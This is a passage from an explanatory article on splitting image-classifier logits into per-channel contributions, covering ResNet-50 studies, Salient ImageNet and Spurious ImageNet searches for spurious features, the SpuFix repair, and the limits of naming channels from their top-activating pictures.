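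Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training pictures of the original class. The patches changed the prediction to the intended class for about 2 in 5 pictures. When the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size, the success rate rose to about 1 in 2. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the other patches weren't working merely by covering up evidence for the original class.

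This is fairly strong evidence that the attributions reflect something real. Few people would guess that a baseball patch could change a picture's classification from whale to shark, and with 1,000 classes the patches would rarely produce the intended one by chance. The higher success rate is a weaker test of the prediction because it allows several attempts per picture.

The experiment doesn't show how often such predictions succeed. The researchers chose the pairs by hand, tested only one network and say that not every comparison reveals a patch that works. The attributions also belonged to combinations of channels, averaged over many pictures, so the result doesn't validate the contribution of any single channel. It also doesn't test the size of a contribution, because a pasted baseball changes many activations at once and may also hide part of the whale.

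### Following contributions through ResNet-50

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, applied integrated gradients to hidden layers at many depths of a ResNet-50. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they computed contributions to the top logit and summed them over positions to get one contribution per channel. They approximated each integral with ten steps, which took about 4.1 hours for 16 layers. A variant of gradient times activation took 1.3 hours.

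They measured how concentrated the contributions were with the Hoyer index. For $n$ channels with contributions $c_k$, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt n - \sum_k |c_k| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2}}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

The concentration score equals 0 if all contributions have the same size and 1 if only one channel contributes. Four channels with contributions of 3, 1, 0 and 0 would score about 0.74. Contributions were more concentrated than activations at every depth, and contributions became more concentrated in later layers. Many channels are thus active in an image but contribute little to the predicted class.

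Melander and colleagues also separately summed each channel's positive and negative contributions over positions. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too, but this relationship weakened with depth. An edge detector, for instance, may respond all over a picture, raising the predicted class's logit in some places and lowering it in others, so its contributions can mostly cancel in the total.

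They found this separation unexpected, but the linear head makes some of it inevitable. With a baseline of zero, a channel in the last feature maps can't raise a logit at one position and lower it at another. But the head doesn't explain the gradual change over the earlier layers.

A sparse autoencoder was used to find channels that work together. This small network learns to rebuild each picture's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, called modes. It had three times as many modes available as there were channels, and the modes reproduced about 85 percent of the variance in the contributions. Modes built from contributions matched ImageNet classes better than modes built from activations, particularly in the middle layers. They also matched classes better than single channels did.

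To test the modes, the researchers found the one that correlated most with each class and either removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode or kept only those channels. For the class "black widow", removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognize black widows but little else. Across the classes, channels chosen from contribution modes worked better than channels chosen from activation modes, and fewer had to be removed to eliminate the network's ability to recognize a class.

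These are good tests of whether the method finds channels that matter to a class. They measure accuracy after changes to whole groups of channels, so they don't show whether removing a channel with a contribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.5. They also compare contributions with activations, so they don't show whether integrated gradients work better than gradient times activation, which takes less compute. The modes use only positive contributions, so they leave out channels that lower the predicted class's logit.

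Other studies of earlier layers also test rankings. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) traced how concepts in one layer of a ResNet-50 influence concepts in a later layer. Adding or deleting concepts in the order given by integrated gradients changed the later layer faster than using the orders from several other methods. *FaCT* (2025) studied B-cos networks, which are designed to make contributions easier to trace. Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the top logit faster than deleting them in the order given by either of two common importance measures. A ranking can pass such tests even if every contribution is twice as large as the effect of removing the concept.

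Each block in ResNet-50 adds its result to its input, so completeness also depends on where contributions are measured. Contributions measured after this addition can account for the whole logit, but those measured inside a block leave out whatever bypasses it. Melander and colleagues describe the same problem in a vision transformer, where removing an entire layer inside one block typically lowered performance by only about 10 percent because the rest of the information went around it.

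## Salient ImageNet: finding spurious features from channel contributions

The baseball patch exposed a spurious association in one network, for a pair of classes that the researchers had picked by hand. In *Salient ImageNet*, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi searched for such associations systematically, applying the same method to hundreds of classes. They used contributions from the last layer, where the logit splits exactly by channel.

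Salient ImageNet calls a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it, like the fingers in pictures of a Band-Aid. Most earlier searches for spurious features began with a list of suspected ones, so they missed any that nobody had thought of. Another approach looked for channels whose activity correlated with the network's mistakes, but this fails when a network relies on the background and still classifies every picture correctly.

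### Five channels per class

Singla and Feizi started with a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, meaning on images with small changes designed to mislead the network. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, but their channels more often respond to things people recognize. Changing an image to increase a channel's activation also produces visible shapes, whereas in an ordinary network it tends to produce noise.

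For each class, Salient ImageNet ranks the channels by average contribution, which is the channel's weight for that class times its mean activation over the training images that the network assigned to the class. The 2,048 average contributions and the bias term add up to the class's average logit over the same images.

Salient ImageNet kept the top five channels and showed them to crowd workers. For each channel, the workers saw the five pictures from the class that activated it most, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the pictures altered to activate it more. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the channel responded to the wires.

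Five workers judged whether each channel responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority vote determined the label. A channel labeled as separate object or background counted as spurious for that class.

The first release covered 232 classes, chosen because some network had classified them especially well or especially badly. Of the 1,160 class-channel pairs, 160 were spurious, and these belonged to 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five channels were spurious. Spurious channels were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so examining more channels per class would probably have found more of them.

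*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-channel pairs to be spurious. These pairs covered 357 classes, and 15 classes had no core channel among their top five.

A channel is spurious relative to a particular class, and the same channel can be core for another. One channel that probably detects mountains is spurious for "ski", "marmot" and "alpine ibex" but core for "valley" and "volcano". Another responds to flowers and is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

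### Noise on the water

A high average contribution shows that the head used a channel, but not that the network needed what the channel detected. To test whether the network needed it, Singla and Feizi used the heatmaps as masks to add random noise to the regions that activated the channel. They chose a noise level at which a person can still recognize the content.

The clearest example is "drake", the male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4 percent of the drake pictures correctly. Adding noise to the region of any spurious channel, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to the region of any core channel, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

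Few classes are as clear as that one. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because it compares the most harmful spurious region with the least harmful core one. Across all classes, noise on spurious regions lowered the accuracy of four ordinary networks about as much as noise on core regions did.

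The contributions come from an adversarially trained network, while the noise tests used ordinary networks with their own channels and weights. The tests therefore can't confirm the size of any contribution. They do show that features found in one network matter to others trained on the same images, which is more useful for finding faults in a dataset.

Noise has a drawback of its own, because networks rarely see pictures with a noisy patch during training. *Spuriosity Rankings*, a follow-up from the same group, uses only natural pictures and sorts them by how strongly they activate a class's spurious channels. The score of a picture is

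$$\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{k\in S_c}\frac{F_k-\mu_{ck}}{\sigma_{ck}},$$

where $S_c$ is the set of spurious channels for class $c$, and $\mu_{ck}$ and $\sigma_{ck}$ are the mean and standard deviation of channel $k$ over the class's pictures. Suppose a class has one spurious channel, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A picture with an activation of 0.9 then scores 2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation makes the score independent of the channel's zero point and scale.

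All 89 networks in the study were less accurate on pictures with low scores, such as otters on land, than on pictures with high scores, such as otters in water. Each class's gap was similar across networks, so the gaps probably come more from the training pictures than from the training method. In some classes the gap was reversed, because the spurious feature was even more strongly associated with a different class.

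Retraining only the linear layer on low-scoring images closed much of the gap with little loss of accuracy. This retraining leaves the channels unchanged, so every change in a contribution comes from its weight. The networks had evidently detected enough of the objects but weighted the surroundings too heavily.

The two follow-ups have different results for adversarial training. Singla and colleagues found with noise tests that it makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features, but in *Spuriosity Rankings* the adversarially trained networks had the smallest gaps. Both results can be true, because a network can react badly to noise added to the water in an image without failing on images that have no water. So neither result alone is enough to determine how much a network relies on its spurious channels.

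### The bird feeder that the averages missed

Ranking channels by average contribution favors those that are active in most pictures of a class. Suppose one channel contributes 0.6 to the logit for "hummingbird" in every picture, while another contributes 3 in 15 percent of the pictures and nothing in the rest. The second channel averages 0.45 and ranks lower, although it can determine the prediction in the pictures where it is active.

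Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore looked for what varies within a class. They start from the same channel contributions, which they write as a list for each picture, with entries $\psi_k = w_{ck}F_k$. They then apply principal component analysis to the lists from all training pictures of the class. This method finds directions at right angles to each other, beginning with the one along which the lists vary most. If $v_l$ is the direction of component $l$ and $\bar\psi_k$ is the average contribution of channel $k$, the component contributes

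$$\alpha_l = \Big(\sum_k v_{lk}\Big)\Big(\sum_k v_{lk}\,(\psi_k-\bar\psi_k)\Big).$$

The second bracket measures how far the picture lies along the direction, and the first measures how much the logit rises with each step. The logit is still an exact sum:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k\bar\psi_k + \sum_l\alpha_l.$$

Suppose two channels contribute 2 and 1 on average, but 4 and 2.5 for a particular image. Their deviations from average are 2 and 1.5, which add up to 3.5. If the two component directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the first component contributes 1.4 × 2.4 = 3.36 and the second contributes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which also add up to 3.5. Almost all of the difference comes from the first component because the two channels rose together.

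For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components that varied most in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They generated a picture for each component by changing a plain gray image to raise the component's value, then kept the ten whose pictures got the highest probability for the class. If the network classifies a generated picture of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird", the feeder alone may be enough for the prediction. Two people checked the components and agreed on 322 spurious ones in 233 classes. Labeling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours.

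Their criterion is stricter than Singla and Feizi's because a spurious feature counts as harmful only if it can trigger the class when the object is absent. They found examples among the nine million photographs in OpenImages. Photographs of graffiti got the label "freight car", and photographs of bees on a feeder got "hummingbird", although "bee" is also a class.

They used these searches to build Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. None of the photographs shows the class object. Their score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random test picture of the class gets a higher class probability than a random photograph with only the spurious feature. A network that always ranks the test picture higher scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The adversarially trained network averaged 0.630. For "flagpole" it scored only 0.279, so it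 usually gave photographs of flags without a pole a higher flagpole probability than real test pictures of flagpoles. A large ConvNeXt trained on the same ImageNet pictures averaged 0.803.

These scores probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the set includes only photographs that at least two of four networks had already misclassified. The comparison with *Salient ImageNet* has a similar bias. In the supplement to *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus and colleagues list 46 classes, out of 100, for which the five-channel method had reported no spurious feature, including "hummingbird" and "koala". But they chose those 100 classes from their own findings. Over all of ImageNet, the five-channel method reported more spurious features than theirs, 630 against 322, though its criterion was looser.

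They also compared the methods on the same network that Singla and Feizi had used. For "hummingbird", the top five channels responded to similar pictures and none responded to the feeder, while at least one of the top five components did. This result supports the point about averages better than the counts do.

Because the components' contributions add up to the class logit, the repair method SpuFix can remove a spurious component by subtracting its contribution. It does this only when the contribution is positive. If a picture has a "hummingbird" logit of 12 and the feeder component contributes 4, the new logit is 8. If the component contributes −1, the logit stays the same.

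SpuFix raised the adversarially trained network's average score from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. Some improvement in the score was inevitable because the photographs had been ranked using the same component. To test the repair independently of that component, the researchers collected ten more photographs for each of three classes without using any network. After the repair, the number of flags classified as "flagpole" fell from 7 of 10 to 0, canal and building scenes classified as "gondola" from 8 to 4, and feeders classified as "hummingbird" from 6 to 3. The test used only thirty photographs, but the fall is large.

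The repair helped other networks much less. To transfer it, Neuhaus and colleagues searched each new network for the direction that varied most closely with the original component. An ordinary ResNet-50 improved from 0.851 to 0.860, and the ConvNeXt from 0.803 to 0.819.

### What a channel's top pictures leave out

Both searches name a feature from the pictures that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much of a channel's effect comes from those pictures. They set the channels of an ordinary ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures through the network each time. They measured the impact on each picture by combining the change in the loss with any change in whether the network's answer was correct. They then computed what share of the total impact came from the pictures that activated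 the channel most.

| Most activating pictures | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.258% | 0.319% |
| Top 100 | 1.522% | 2.007% |
| Top 10 percent | 31.42% | 39.38% |
| Top half | 77.46% | 84.55% |

In the last stage, each of the top 15 images contributes about ten times as much to the channel's effect as an average image, but 15 images are so few that together they account for almost none of it. A name for the channel based on them could fit those images but not most of the others.

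Channel 136 in the last stage has this problem. At high activations it responds to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dogs and similar animals. Someone who looked only at its top pictures would call it a snow channel. If it then contributed to the logit for "husky" in a photograph of a dog on a carpet, that person would conclude that the network had relied on snow. The contribution would be calculated correctly, but the channel might have responded to the dog.

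Singla and Feizi's procedure offers some protection against this because it takes the top pictures from within the class, so snow scenes without dogs never represent a channel for "husky". They also checked whether the label still fit lower-ranked pictures. For each spurious channel, they took the 65 pictures of the class that activated it most, about 5 percent of the class, and had workers compare the five highest with the five lowest. In 152 of the 160 cases, most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing.

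The extended study went down to the top 260 images, about a fifth of each class. Labels held for 96.5 percent of the core pairs but 86.8 percent of the spurious ones. Doubtful labels are therefore more common among the spurious channels, which the method is meant to find. Neither check covers the remaining four fifths of a class, where the channel's contributions are smaller but not necessarily negligible.

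Oikarinen and Weng tried to describe the whole range of a channel's activity with a weighted list of concepts, such as a large weight for "snow" and a smaller one for "dog". A second model used the description to predict the channel's activation on new pictures. For the ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method.

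Oikarinen and Weng also fed the predicted activations back into the network in place of the real ones. They scored the descriptions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the channel's mean. The new descriptions averaged 0.073, compared with 0.022 for the best earlier ones. The descriptions or the predicting model could be responsible for the low scores, but Oikarinen and Weng believe that much of the difficulty lies in the channels, which may have no short description.

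### Other terms with the same total

If channels are hard to name, one might split the logit into something else. The head allows this. Write $W$ for the table of weights and $F$ for the list of pooled activations. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$z = b + WF = b + (WM^{-1})(MF).$$

Inserting $M$ and its inverse between the pooling and the linear layer leaves every picture's logits unchanged. But the head now takes the mixtures $MF$ as input instead of the channels, and it has different weights for them.

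In the dog-and-cat example, the pooled activations are 2, 0.5 and 1. One possible set of mixtures is channel 1 plus channel 2, channel 2 plus channel 3, and channel 3 plus channel 1, with values 2.5, 1.5 and 3. The dog weights on these mixtures are 0, −1 and 1.5, and the cat weights are 1.25, 0.75 and −0.25.

| | Dog, by channel | Dog, by mixture | Cat, by channel | Cat, by mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
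| First term | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3.125 |
| Second term | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Third term | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Bias term | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Logit | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The two lists differ in every term except the bias, but both are complete, so completeness alone isn't enough to choose between them. The mixtures, like the channels, are never negative, so we can't rule them out by their sign either.

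The usual reply is that the network treats the channels separately, because the ReLU before the pooling acts on each one alone. If two channels have inputs of 3 and −2, the ReLU turns them into 3 and 0, which add up to 3, whereas adding the inputs before applying the ReLU gives 1. Apart from reordering the channels or multiplying each by a positive number, any such change before the ReLU would give a different network. Mixing the channels after the ReLU is just another way of writing the same head.

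This is a good reason to prefer channels when describing how the network computes a logit, though a weaker one for ConvNeXt, whose last block ends without a ReLU. Having its own ReLU doesn't guarantee that a channel represents only one thing, as channel 136 shows.

*FaCT* instead uses a sparse autoencoder to replace the channels with learned concepts, each with its own direction. With a linear head, this would already give a sum with one term per concept, plus a remainder for whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Suppose it rebuilds the activations (2, 0.5, 1) as one unit of a concept with direction (2, 0, 1) and 0.4 units of a concept with direction (0, 1, 0). The concepts' contributions to the dog logit are then 3.5 and −0.4, and the missing 0.1 of channel 2 leaves a remainder of −0.1.

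*FaCT* avoids the remainder by passing only the rebuilt activations to the later layers, so the logits depend only on the concepts. Its B-cos layers also make the sum exact at earlier depths. These layers have no biases, and each multiplies its usual output by a power of the cosine between its weights and its input. If the power is 1 and the cosine is 0.5, the layer acts on that input like a linear layer with its weights halved. Multiplying these input-specific weights through the layers gives each concept's contribution to the logit. In one picture of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the color yellow contributed 4.3 percent of the logit.

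In a user study, people found these concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. But the sum describes a purpose-built network, and applying it to an existing ResNet-50 would change the logits. The weights for each picture also depend on all the concepts together, so removing one concept at an early layer may not lower the logit by that concept's contribution.

It has become less certain that channels need replacing at all. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard case against single units, that many respond to unrelated things. One unit in GoogLeNet, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata blamed GoogLeNet's architecture instead, and reported that ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, made 99 to 100 percent of the units in its last layer easy to interpret.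 In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), research at Anthropic that covered only language models, Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Cammarata's result is more relevant here because it concerns an image classifier, but it applies to the improved network. In the original GoogLeNet, almost no unit in the last layer was easy to interpret, so the layer with exact contributions was also the hardest to understand. The result gives some hope that a classifier's logits can be exact sums of contributions from channels that are easy to interpret, but one still has to check the channels of a given ResNet-50.

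### What lies behind a contribution

Even if a channel has one clear meaning, its contribution measures only its direct effect on the logit. The calculation starts from the pooled activations, so it leaves out how the network produced them.

A channel in an earlier layer has no term in the sum, even if it is important. If a channel in the third stage detects water and feeds twenty channels in the last stage, its influence on the "drake" logit is spread over their twenty contributions, and none of the twenty may look like a water detector. Finding such a channel requires computing contributions at its own layer, and these are only approximate in a ResNet-50.

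The sign of a contribution can also be misleading. Doumanoglou and colleagues model activations as a combination of a concept and a "distractor", which is anything unrelated to the concept. Suppose a boat raises only channel 1, while bright light raises channels 1 and 2 equally. A picture with one unit of boat and two units of brightness then has activations of 3 and 2. To measure the boat alone, the head has to subtract channel 2 from channel 1, so a good classifier might have weights of 1 and −1 for "boat".

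The contributions are then 3 and −2. Channel 2 only detects brightness, and its negative weight cancels the brightness in channel 1, but its contribution looks like strong evidence against a boat. If the brightness rises from 2 to 5, the contributions become 6 and −5, but their sum stays at 1.

For this reason, Doumanoglou and colleagues learn two directions for each concept. One measures how much of the concept is present, here channel 1 minus channel 2. The other describes how the activations change when more of the concept is added, here channel 1 alone. A concept's contribution is the amount present times the change in the logit per added unit. This gives 1 for the boat and 0 for the brightness, which matches what the classifier responds to. The right directions are hard to find in a real network, where nobody knows the distractors in advance.

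The boat example also shows why it matters that channels change together. A contribution is a channel's effect on the logit when the other channels stay fixed, but changing the scene usually changes the others too. The table gives invented contributions to the "drake" logit for a duck on a pond and for the same duck on a lawn.

| Channel | On the pond | On the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.2 | 0.1 |
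| Reflections | 0.6 | 0 |
| Feathers | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Grass | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Sum | 3.2 | 0.7 |

If only the water channel changed, removing the water would lower the drake logit by at most 1.2. The logit actually falls by 2.5 because the reflections also disappear, the grass lowers the logit, and the feathers look slightly different. If the other channels changed differently, they could partly cancel the drop from the water channel, and the logit would fall by less than 1.2.

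Both numbers are useful. The 1.2 is the water channel's contribution in the first picture, and the 2.5 is how much the prediction depended on the pond. The second can't be read off the contributions and requires another picture, so the noise tests, the otters on land and the flags without flagpoles were necessary even though the split at the last layer was exact.
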